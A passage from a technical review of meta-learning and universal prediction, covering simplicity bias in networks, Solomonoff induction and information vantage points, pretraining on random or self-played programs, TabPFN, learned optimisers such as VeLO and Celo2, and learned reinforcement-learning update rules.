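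Another experiment tested whether a preference for simplicity could replace a human choice of model. The learner combined the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, with those of a larger image transformer, and was penalised for relying on the transformer. GoogLeNet alone scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10, a small image collection, and 69.8% on the much larger ImageNet, while the transformer scored 72.0% and 81.1%. The combination scored 93.9% and 81.1%, matching the better network on each dataset, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0% against GoogLeNet's 75.2%. So one learner can suit both small and large datasets, but people still chose the two networks and decided which one counted as simpler.

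### Simplicity bias in untrained networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a much stronger initial bias in a different setting. They studied functions from seven binary digits to one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 digits describes each function completely, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) functions. They measured how much Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, shortened each string, as a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

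Researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of each function with complexity $K$ was roughly proportional to $2^{-K}$, much as in Solomonoff's prior. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, which cancels this bias, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity, whereas a uniform draw from all functions would nearly always give a complex one.

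A slightly weaker bias does not have the same effect. If a function's probability were proportional to $2^{-0.9K}$, functions with complexity 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as those with complexity 20.

Mingard and colleagues tested how much this balance matters by changing it. In networks that use the non-linear function tanh, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the preference for simplicity. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker preference did much worse on simple targets, even though they still favoured the simplest functions over the average function by a factor of about $10^{25}$. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

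This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, though a wider spread of weights could also affect training in other ways. Mingard and colleagues partly ruled this out by using Bayes' rule to combine each network's initial bias with the training data. The result predicted fairly well how complex the functions found by training would be. Widening the spread also made networks generalise worse on the standard image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10.

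The bias explains why such networks generalise at all, but it does not fully explain why some learners are better than others. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that arise during training.

### Simple in which language?

These experiments measure simplicity by repeated blocks, arithmetic expressions and Lempel–Ziv compression, and these measures can give conflicting results. A sequence of ninety-nine zeros followed by a 1 is easy to compress, but the repeated-block measure gives it the highest complexity possible for 100 digits.

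Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem, because it depends on the choice of universal machine. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior is a preference for simplicity in some language. We can construct that language by giving the shortest names to whatever the prior favours. In the earlier example with numbers from 0 to 18, a language could have a one-symbol name for the contrived cubic and require a long program for the straight line. A learner using that language would pick the cubic as the simpler of the two.

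The constant separating two machines doesn't grow with the data, but it can be as large as we like. If a rival's 100-bit program needs a 10,000-bit interpreter on our machine, the bound on total extra loss is 10,100 bits. Over 10,000 predictions, that bound averages just over one bit each, which is worse than the one bit each guaranteed by always saying 50%. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme case. If a machine's shortest program for a sequence has more than $m$ bits, nothing guarantees fewer than $m$ errors in the first $m$ predictions.

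With enough data, a forecaster recovers from a bad choice of machine, because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted, but an agent may never recover, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI uses a Solomonoff-style mixture of all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

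"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic prior" from any rule that a computer can follow, such as "never leave this room". The construction adds an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys but gives it no reward ever again after one violation. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the prior gives this environment 99% of the weight. Leaving the room is then worth at most 0.01, so the agent will stay as long as it expects more than that from staying. It never finds out that the threat is false, because what it sees in the room would be the same if the threat were real. The prior is still universal, because it gives every computable environment some weight.

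The same construction makes Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depend on the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that additional exploration can reduce the problem. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent occasionally picks a possible environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if it were the real one. In the example, the agent would then ignore the threat about once in every hundred picks. This helps if the threat is false, but if it is real, the agent loses all its future reward the first time it ignores it.

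The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has pressed a more general form of the objection, which Ebtekar and colleagues state as "low complexity relative to what, and why?" A defence of Solomonoff induction seems to need both a reason to prefer one language and a reason to expect the world to be simple in it, and the mathematics provides neither. Experience might provide them, since short programs in ordinary programming languages describe much of what we observe. Ebtekar and colleagues find this argument in Goldblum and colleagues' paper and object that it infers from past datasets to future ones. Their no-free-lunch corollary for sequences of tasks also applies to that inference. Goldblum and colleagues accept that nobody can prove facts about real-world datasets mathematically.

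### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues reply by redefining simplicity as how accessible a piece of information is to a particular observer. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with an Internet connection can fetch it with a short command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title. They call everything within an observer's reach the observer's information vantage point.

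In the formal version, the universal machine has a second input, $q$, which holds all this information. It might be a snapshot of the World Wide Web, including every available programming language and trained model. Let $M^q(x)$ be the probability that a random program with access to $q$ produces output beginning with $x$. If a better language than the machine's own is available, its interpreter is already in $q$, so a program needs only a short pointer to it, perhaps a few dozen bits in place of a 10,000-bit interpreter.

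Now take a rival predictor $\mu_p$ with code $p$, which may include any amount of stored data. Ebtekar and colleagues define the information that $p$ contains about the data $x$, beyond what is in $q$, as

$$MI^q(p:x)=\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

This is the number of bits by which access to $p$ as well as $q$ would reduce the universal predictor's loss. Their Theorem 3 states that for every $p$, $q$ and $x$,

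$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le MI^q(p:x)-MI^p(q:x)+c\le MI^q(p:x)+c'$$

where $L$ is total log loss and the constants $c$ and $c'$ depend only on the basic machine. In words, apart from a constant, a rival can beat the universal predictor only by as many bits as its code already contains about the data and the vantage point lacks.

The proof is short:

1. A machine with access to $p$ can run the rival's code, so $M^p(x)$ is at least a fixed fraction of $\mu_p(x)$.
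2. The rival's advantage is therefore at most $\log_2\big(M^p(x)/M^q(x)\big)$ plus a constant.
3. This logarithm equals $\log_2\big(M^{p,q}(x)/M^q(x)\big)-\log_2\big(M^{p,q}(x)/M^p(x)\big)$, which is $MI^q(p:x)-MI^p(q:x)$.
4. The second term can't be negative by more than a constant, because extra information can always be ignored.

Suppose the data are 1,000 future coin tosses. A rival with the results already in its code has no loss, while the universal predictor loses about 1,000 bits. Theorem 3 allows this gap because the rival's code contains 1,000 bits of information about the data. If the code instead contains a million random digits unrelated to the tosses, Theorem 3 allows the rival almost no advantage, whereas the older bound allows an advantage of a million bits because it depends on program length.

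Another theorem in the paper shows that nobody can create such a rival without already having the information. A short procedure that uses only $q$ and random numbers may produce very long code, but on average that code contains no more new information about the data than the procedure's length plus a constant. The chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is at most about one in a million.

This is a reason to prefer the straight line to the contrived cubic. An ordinary program can choose the line once it is given that 4 goes to 4. But we could identify that particular cubic only from all three observations, unless we had already built equivalent information into the program.

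### How much of the objection remains?

The reply's main strength is that it doesn't assume the world is simple. Ebtekar and colleagues promise only that no realistic alternative will do much better than $M^q$. Wolpert's theorem still applies to $M^q$.

The choice of language now matters less, but it still matters because the constants depend on the basic machine, and a perverse choice could make them enormous. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest agreeing on a machine that is easy to build from physical parts and keeps the constants small. That is sensible, but people would be using their existing knowledge to choose the machine.

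Adding information to $q$ doesn't automatically help either. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book itself, so the library wouldn't make any book more accessible.

How the predictor uses earlier tasks also matters for a meta-learner. If they are part of $q$ and the predictor starts afresh on each new task, Theorem 3 limits its regret on every task separately. With a limit of 100 bits per task, the total over 1,000 tasks could reach 100,000 bits. If the predictor treats all the tasks as one long sequence, the limit against a single 100-bit rival is about 100 bits in total, but the predictor can come to assign very high probability to old patterns continuing. After a long run of zeros it gives almost no probability to a 1, whereas a predictor that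 starts afresh must still allow for one.

### Limited computation and real networks

Theorem 3 covers only log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving probabilities. Many decisions don't allow hedging. If a predictor must answer 0 or 1 and we count its mistakes, an adversary can construct a sequence on which every answer from $M^q$ is wrong. A rival that gave the sequence's more common digit as its answer every time would be right at least half the time, though its code contains almost no information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence is unnatural, because constructing it requires the uncomputable $M^q$. They speculate that a modified bound may cover other losses, but they haven't proved one.

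A more serious limitation is that the theorem gives the universal predictor unlimited time. A short program plus a 128-bit key can reproduce the entire output stream of a good cipher, so the universal predictor would lose only a few hundred bits before predicting the stream almost perfectly. A practical learner could not distinguish the stream from noise unless it could break the cipher.

For the same reason, better algorithms count for almost nothing in the theorem. Ebtekar and colleagues write that with infinite computation, "perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer". In their terms, the transformer's design adds little information that an unlimited search couldn't have found. In practice the design made an enormous difference, because nobody had the computing power for that search. Much of what a meta-learner might gain is of this kind, such as a faster learning procedure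 or a better order in which to try hypotheses. A theory of meta-learning under realistic limits would have to measure such gains, but Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between data and computing time to other work.

It is still unclear how closely real networks resemble the ideal of Solomonoff induction. Mingard and colleagues' results are some evidence of a resemblance, and researchers have trained networks on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction. Another result shows that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. But a narrow network is not the same as a short program. Goldblum and colleagues note that a standard transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well. Nobody has shown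 that practical training favours short programs in general.

The theory does give a precise way to ask whether the algorithm or the data caused a mistake. Image classifiers, for example, sometimes tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background, and the cause is often unclear. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest asking what $M^q$ would do with the same pictures, although no one can run it to find out. If $M^q$ made the same mistake, a better general-purpose algorithm wouldn't help, and the classifier would need more information.

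## Can a model learn to predict real data from artificial data alone?

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's mixture of all programs, but a neural network can learn to imitate it by training on the outputs of random programs. Researchers can then test the network on English text, photographs or music. This is the most direct test of domain-agnostic training, because none of the training data come from these domains.

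### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks this way. Each task is a random program in a minimal language with seven instructions, which move along a strip of memory, change the number stored there, loop and print. A program runs for at most 1,000 steps and prints up to 256 symbols. The network reads only the output, one symbol at a time, and predicts the next symbol. To keep its average log loss low, it has to weigh the programs that could have produced the symbols so far, much as Bayes' rule would.

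The team couldn't compare the networks with Solomonoff's predictor, so they also trained some on a simpler source with a known best predictor. This source produces binary digits whose probabilities depend on a varying number of earlier digits. Large transformers matched the best predictor, as did large LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. Networks can therefore learn to combine hypotheses almost perfectly, at least when the hypotheses come from a small family.

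Transfer was much weaker. The team trained networks on random programs, then tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers showed only "a small increase in accuracy". The team tested no natural data, and they note that their random programs don't necessarily favour the tasks people care about. For example, a program that prints the works of Shakespeare is possible but unlikely to be drawn at random.

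Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, explain why this rarity matters. Suppose one kind of sequence makes up a millionth of the training data, and the ideal predictor would be sure of every digit in it. A network that assigns 50–50 odds to 10,000 of those digits loses 10,000 extra bits. Averaged over all the training data, that is only 0.01 bits per sequence, so correcting the error would barely reduce the training loss. Li and Teng prove that a network with nearly ideal average loss predicts well on average, but can do very badly in rare environments.

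The choice of programming language matters for the same reason. If program lengths in two languages differ by up to 10 bits, moving from programs in one language to programs in the other can multiply Li and Teng's penalty for imperfect training by about a million. Designers can reduce the penalty for one family of tasks by giving that family a larger share of the training data, but they have to choose which family to favor.

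### Random networks as a source of data

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, extended the test to real data. Bloem argues that a model can learn from noise that a computer has processed, because a learner needs structure, and computation can add structure even though it can't add information. For example, a monkey typing at random can be far more likely to produce a given text on a computer than on a typewriter, because it only has to type a program that prints the text, and the program can be much shorter than the text.

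Bloem's generator, an LSTM with random weights, turns a string of random characters into one with partly predictable patterns. Passing the result through more random LSTMs adds structure. Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million such sequences, each 512 characters long, and tested them on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code without further training.

The baseline was a simple Markov model, which counts what followed the last few characters earlier in the same passage. The transformers did substantially better than the Markov model on the real data, and larger ones did better still. But the Markov model did better on most of the artificial tests. In one of these, six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse, so half of the sequence is predictable, yet the transformers didn't solve it. Bloem accepts that a truly universal model would solve such a task easily and that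 "universal" is a slight overstatement.

The generator may explain this odd pattern. Random LSTMs gave better results than random programs of the kind Grau-Moya and colleagues used. Bloem suggests this is because LSTMs run well on graphics chips and so do more computation in the same time, or because random LSTMs happen to favour patterns like those in natural language. If the second explanation is right, some of the success comes from a bias in an architecture that people designed for sequences.

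### A generator that adapts to the learner

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let the source of data change during training. Two transformers of the same design start with random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal language like the one above, and the learner predicts their outputs, which are sequences of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). Each round has four steps:

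1. The generator writes new programs, and the system adds some old programs and slightly altered copies of successful ones.
2. A simulated computer runs them all, supplying random bytes to any program that asks for input.
3. The learner takes one training step on the outputs.
4. The system gives each program a reward, and the generator becomes more likely to write programs like those with high rewards.

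A penalty keeps the generator fairly close to a prior that favours short programs, as Solomonoff's does.

The main difficulty is choosing the reward. If the generator were rewarded for outputs that are hard to predict, it could print random bytes, which would teach the learner nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead look at how the learner's weights have changed over the second half of training so far, then calculate how a program's output would change the weights now. The reward is high if the output would have a strong effect along the same line as the recent changes.

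An output that the learner already predicts well barely changes the weights, so it gets little reward. Random bytes change the weights too, but that change should be unrelated to what the learner has been learning. Programs that extend the learner's recent progress get the highest rewards.

By round 512, the generator had written programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences whose values wrap around at 256. None of these appeared in 164 million programs drawn at random.

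### Results on text, images, audio and DNA

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learners zero-shot, meaning without any training on the test datasets. They converted web text, small photographs, speech, melodies, DNA and computer code into bytes. Guessing uniformly over all byte values gives a loss of 8 bits per byte.

On each dataset, the loss $L$ fell predictably as the computation $C$ spent on self-play increased:

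$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the limit that the loss approaches as computation increases, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly it does so. For text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the remaining gap between the loss and $E$. The table compares these exponents with published ones for models trained directly on natural data.

| Data | Self-play | Training on natural data |
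|---|---:|---:|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Photographs, two encodings | 0.066 and 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |

It is remarkable that the loss falls at all on such different data. But the loss has a higher floor with self-play, so similar exponents don't mean similar predictions. The fits also look imprecise, since the two exponents for photographs come from the same pictures with their bytes in a different order.

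The DNA result is less impressive than it looks from the exponent. The file uses only eight symbols, the four bases in upper and lower case, so a predictor using only that fact needs 3 bits per byte. One that also uses the fact that the case rarely changes needs little more than 2. Small learners with one million parameters scored 2.29 bits per byte, so they may have learned from the context which symbols occur and little about DNA itself.

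The table shows how much the generator contributes, using the same small learners. Each loss is in bits per byte and is computed from the averaged predictions of four learners. In the "shuffled rewards" version, the system randomly reassigned the rewards among the programs in each round.

| Data | Full system | Shuffled rewards | Random programs only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
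| C source code | 4.16 | 4.79 | 7.92 |
| Photographs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 2.27 | 2.91 | 3.93 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.02 |

A score of 5.34 on text is still poor, since an ordinary zip program needs about 3 bits per byte on long English texts. But random programs from the fixed prior barely helped with text, and in larger experiments they led to much slower improvement than self-play. A language that can express every pattern isn't enough if most of the training programs are useless.

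Shuffling the rewards made the results worse, which is fair evidence that the reward works, as Cowsik and colleagues argue. But the shuffled version kept about three quarters of the full system's advantage over random programs on text and melodies, and over a third on photographs, so at this size much of the gain doesn't depend on rewarding the right programs. Some of it may come from a sensible bias that people built into the archive, which supplies programs for mutation. The archive sorts programs by length and depth of nested loops and draws equally from each group, which keeps otherwise rare structures common.

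Cowsik and colleagues also trained models on random grammars, which are sets of rules for building sequences out of nested phrases. These models beat self-play on text and code, which contain a lot of nesting, but did much worse on images, music and audio. Training on real data doesn't guarantee broad transfer either. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on bytes of real data generally transferred weakly to kinds of data they hadn't seen.

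### Learning new tasks from examples

The self-play learner could also learn in context. In the sum task, each example contains two bytes followed by their sum, again wrapping around at 256. The learner first guessed common bytes, then copied earlier ones, and then spread its probability widely after several confident mistakes. After about four examples it began to get the lower four binary digits of the sum right, and after eight, the upper four as well.

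With enough examples, it reached almost 100% accuracy at reversing strings, looking up values in a list of pairs, and tracking a stack (a list where the last item added is the first removed). It also improved at finding the largest or smallest of several bytes. Models trained on random programs showed little of this ability, and those trained on grammars were good at looking up pairs but weak on the other tasks. All six tasks are short computations on bytes, which suit a learner trained on short programs. These results therefore don't show that it could learn a task that depends on knowledge of the world.

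### How free of natural data was it?

The researchers used some natural data to choose the training settings, though none of it changed the weights directly. They picked learning rates, the batch size and the strength of the generator's penalty by average loss on web text and DNA. They call this limited leakage, which seems right. It matters least for images and audio, which they didn't use to choose settings. They also chose the reward after trying several at small scale, and support the choice with scores on natural datasets. They added ten shortcuts to the programming language for patterns that people often use in such programs. The random-program baseline had the same shortcuts, so they can't explain the generator's advantage.

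All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters and read at most 4,096 bytes at a time. Nobody yet knows whether the trend continues at the size of current language models.

### Universal structure and contingent facts

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by separating two things that a model learns from natural data. Universal structure, such as copying, recursion and nesting, occurs in data from many sources. Contingent facts belong to a particular world or dataset, like the spelling of an English word or the capital of France. Their formula for the loss is equivalent to

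$$L=E_0+aN^{-\alpha}+bF^{-\beta}+cS^{-\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $F$ the amount of contingent information and $S$ the amount of universal structure available to the model. The other symbols on the right are constants. Self-play can increase $S$ but not $F$, so the missing facts add a fixed amount to the loss. Because self-play improves about as quickly as training on natural data, Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure accounts for an important part of what ordinary pre-training teaches.

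This is plausible, but the equation is an assumption, and nobody has measured $S$. It predicts the observed curve only if we also assume that self-play produces universal structure at a suitable rate. The division also isn't clean in practice, because the input itself contains contingent facts. For example, a learner can learn which letters are common from 4,000 bytes of English. Cowsik and colleagues accept that a model with unlimited context could in theory learn any domain this way.

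The distinction suggests using self-play to teach a model universal structure before it learns facts from natural data. Cowsik and colleagues tried this with a model of 24.4 million parameters. After self-play, it needed 421 million bytes of image data to finish training, compared with 588 million from random weights. For audio, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. The difference in loss had shrunk considerably by the end of training, so the main benefit was speed. The self-play runs used up to 34 billion bytes, about 200 times the number saved on either dataset, so they would be worthwhile only if many later models could start from the same weights.

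### TabPFN and a generator built for tables

Training on artificial data already works very well for tables, such as a spreadsheet of patients with a column to predict. TabPFN is a transformer that takes the complete and incomplete rows together and fills in the column's missing values in a single pass. Its inner loop is in-context learning, and its outer loop is training on artificial tables.

Most of these tables come from structural causal models, in which the generator computes each variable from its causes, plus some noise. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of tables at about 130 million and says the prior imitates real tables, with uneven noise, mixed column types and columns that affect each other non-linearly.

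The original TabPFN could handle up to 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical columns, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). *TabPFN-3*, a technical report from the model's developer, Prior Labs, describes a version that handles a million rows and still trains only on artificial data. On TabArena, the standard benchmark, one pass of TabPFN-3 beat every other model, including combinations of models that engineers had tuned, by a significant margin. Prior Labs has since released TabPFN-3.5, in September 2026 according to its *Changelog*.

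A model can learn to predict real data very well from artificial data alone, provided that people who understand the real data design the generator. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) attributes the long success of decision trees on tables to biases that suit irregular data and columns of mixed types. Some of TabPFN's rivals now include decision trees in their generators, which passes these biases on to the network. It is harder to tell how much a better prior adds, because TabPFN's second version changed both the prior and the architecture.

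A model trained on artificial data from a carefully designed prior can still learn from real data. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites evidence that further training on real tables can improve the second version of TabPFN, and Prior Labs' *Model Overview* lists a variant of TabPFN-2.5 that was further trained on real tables.

### Why the data can't be the whole explanation

Ebtekar and colleagues object that artificial data can't by themselves explain success on unseen inputs, even if the data come from Solomonoff's own mixture. There are about $10^{9{,}864}$ possible sequences of 4,096 bytes, and 34 billion bytes of training data contain only about eight million of them. By the no-free-lunch theorem, those eight million don't determine what to predict for the rest, so the architecture and the training algorithm must supply some of the bias. Ebtekar and colleagues want researchers to investigate how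 close to universal this bias is before training begins.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same sequences of 256 symbols and then tested them on sequences of 1,024. On the binary source with a known best predictor, the LSTMs still predicted well, but the transformers didn't. Since the data were the same, the difference came from the networks.

The data matter too. When Cowsik and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward but kept the architecture the same, the loss on text rose from 5.34 to 10.62 bits per byte, which is worse than a uniform guess. But they used the same kind of transformer throughout, so their experiments can't separate its contribution from that of self-play. Repeating them with LSTMs would be a good first step towards separating the two.

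## How far do learned update rules carry beyond their training problems?

Cowsik and colleagues replaced natural data with self-play, but they still trained their networks with a hand-designed update rule. Clune's second pillar is to learn this rule too. A learned update rule might transfer better than a trained model, because it doesn't have to contain facts about any subject. Gradient descent contains none, and it works on both images and English. But the outer loop improves a rule only on the tasks it runs, so the rule may come to depend on features that other tasks lack.

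### How the outer loop learns a rule

Ordinary gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale the step. A learned optimiser replaces such formulas with a small neural network. In a standard design that Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe, the small network takes in a weight's gradient, its running averages and a few similar numbers, and returns a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$. The rule then subtracts

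$$\Delta\theta=\lambda_1\,d\,e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

from the weight, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are usually 0.001. The same small network handles every weight, so it can train networks of any size.

The outer loop repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task and create a new network with random weights.
2. Train this network with the current rule for $N$ steps.
3. Add up its losses along the way.
4. Change the parameters of the rule so as to lower that sum, averaged over tasks.

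In reinforcement learning the networks are agents, and the outer loop tries to raise their rewards.

### Why this training is difficult

One way to do the last step is to differentiate through the whole training run, which multiplies one factor per inner step. Over 2,000 steps, the product would be about 400 million if every factor were 1.01, and about two billionths if every factor were 0.99. The real factors are matrices that change from step to step, but the gradient can explode or vanish in the same way.

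Evolution strategies avoid this calculation. The system makes small random changes to the rule, trains networks with each version, and moves the rule towards the versions that did better. The results are noisy, and each comparison takes at least two training runs. Another solution is to split the training run into short pieces and differentiate through one piece at a time. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that this causes bias, because the calculation leaves out any effects an update has after its piece ends.

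Judging update rules on short training runs favors rules that make fast early progress, even if they do worse over longer runs. Suppose a single weight starts at 10, the loss is half its square, and each gradient includes random noise with a variance of 1. After ten steps, the expected loss is 0.17 with a step size of 0.5 and 17.9 with a step size of 0.05. After 200 steps, the larger step size still gives 0.17, because the noise keeps pushing the weight away from zero, while the smaller one gives 0.013. An outer loop that compared rules by their loss after ten steps would choose the larger step size.

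A method called persistent evolution strategies updates the rule after each short piece of a training run, but keeps track of earlier random changes to the rule so that their effects on later losses are still counted. This removes the bias that comes from cutting up the run. Huang and colleagues point out that an imbalance remains. If every run starts from random weights, the outer loop spends much of its time on early steps that the rule already handles well, and too little on later ones, where small errors have accumulated and training is more likely to fail.

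Training an update rule also takes a lot of computation, because each outer step includes much ordinary training. Researchers can reduce the computation by using a few tiny tasks, but the rule may overfit them, just as a classifier can overfit its training images.

### VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to overcome overfitting through scale. At Google, they trained a learned optimiser on thousands of tasks, including image classifiers and language models, for about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's own AI chip). According to *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), this was about ten times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. On the VeLO team's own benchmark, the optimiser was at least four times as fast as Adam on half of the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14% of them, even though the team had tuned Adam's step size. VeLO supposedly needed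 no tuning, and the user only had to enter the number of training steps.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, then tested VeLO independently on four problems from MLCommons, an industry benchmark: classifying images, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans and predicting properties of molecules. They compared how quickly VeLO and hand-designed optimisers at default settings reached a target result. An optimiser that was always the fastest would score 1.

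| Optimiser | Training data, by time | Training data, by steps | New data, by time | New data, by steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO with 75% of the steps entered | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW, a variant of Adam | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adam reduced the training loss much faster than VeLO, even though VeLO's outer loop had trained VeLO to do this, but VeLO did better on new data. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this is because several of the problems were prone to overfitting, which gave an advantage to the optimiser that reduced the training loss less effectively. They may be right, but people usually want good results on new data, so the table is less damaging to VeLO than the paper's conclusion that it doesn't provide faster training.

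Their finding about tuning is more convincing. When they entered the real number of steps, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but missed the one for advertisements. Entering 75% of that number reversed both results. Users therefore have to tune the number they enter for each problem.

Rezk and colleagues also suspect that VeLO did well on its own benchmark partly because those tasks were more like its training tasks than the MLCommons problems were. Later results support this, and show that VeLO still depended on the task distribution despite having trained on thousands of tasks. Moudgil and colleagues report that it failed to generalise to tasks with more than 600 million parameters, and that agents learning Atari games with it stopped improving at low scores.

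### Cheaper optimisers that learn less

More recent optimisers have needed far less compute to train. *Celo* (2025) simplified VeLO's design and took 24 GPU-hours to train. Moudgil and colleagues trained its successor, Celo2, in only 4.5, using four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and runs of at most 2,000 steps. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in its training tasks, and did better than AdamW, the standard version of Adam. It also trained an image transformer for 50,000 steps and reached VeLO's final loss in about half of them.

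Celo2 transfers well partly because it learns less than Celo. Celo also learned how to change the step size during a run, and Moudgil and colleagues blame this for its failure on large tasks. Celo2 lets users tune the step size and rescales each update to a standard size, so the learned network only has to supply a direction. During training, the team also rescaled the weights of the practice networks at random to imitate a wider range of tasks. Without this random rescaling, the loss on a small language model was 4.42 instead of 3.81.

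Celo2 also borrows from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser. Muon takes a running average of past gradients and applies an operation that strengthens the average's weaker directions. Celo2 applies the same operation to the output of its learned network instead. In one test on a language model with 124 million parameters, the two optimisers differed only in the input to this operation. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the learned network made almost no difference to the final loss, which was 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon.

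Huang and colleagues kept Celo2's design but changed how the outer loop trained it. Their method, ELO, saves a practice network at the point where its loss was lowest, and about 80% of later runs resume from a saved network instead of starting again. On its own, this made training unstable, because the rule was trained on difficult late steps before it could handle the early ones. ELO therefore first trains the rule to imitate a hand-designed optimiser, then gradually lets it deviate. Muon was the best optimiser for Celo2 to imitate.

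The improved Celo2 outperformed AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. On ImageNet, an image transformer reached 76.4% accuracy with the improved Celo2 and 74.0% with AdamW. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well between model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. These are good results for an optimiser trained in less than seven GPU-hours, but the outer loop is refining a human design that supplies much of the inductive bias.

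### From toy worlds to Atari

An update rule must do more in reinforcement learning, because a reward may come long after the action that earned it. Hand-designed algorithms usually rely on a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. They also use later predictions to correct earlier ones, a technique called bootstrapping.

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried to learn both parts from scratch. Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), trains agents that output action probabilities and 30 other numbers with no fixed meaning. For each moment, LPG takes in:

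- the reward, and how much later rewards should count
- whether the episode has ended
- the probability the agent gave to the action it chose
- the agent's 30 numbers before and after the action

LPG then returns an adjustment to the probability of that action and new targets for the 30 numbers. Its inputs don't include the agent's observations or which actions the agent takes, so it can train agents in completely different environments. This restriction is an inductive bias that people built in.

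The outer loop trained LPG in 15 toy environments. Most were small grids where agents collected objects, and the others were chains of choices in which the first choice determined the reward at the end. The 30 numbers came to encode expected rewards, although nothing in LPG's design required them to. A small network could recover the usual value function from them almost as accurately as from a standard method, as well as versions that gave less weight to distant rewards.

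Oh and colleagues then used LPG to train new agents on Atari games, where the agents beat human scores in 14 games. LPG did worse overall than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, but did better in a few games and in most of the toy environments. LPG's own training tended to become very unstable when the team removed any one of several stabilising measures, and people still had to choose settings such as the step size for each new environment.

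LPG's agents beat human scores in more Atari games as the team added toy environments to its training, and the chain environments helped a great deal. But Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, point out that this comparison covered only three sets of environments and changed their number and type together. To separate the two, they trained LPG on different numbers of random grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Training on more random worlds led to better results, but five worlds that people had designed to involve chance and delayed rewards worked better than 64 random ones.

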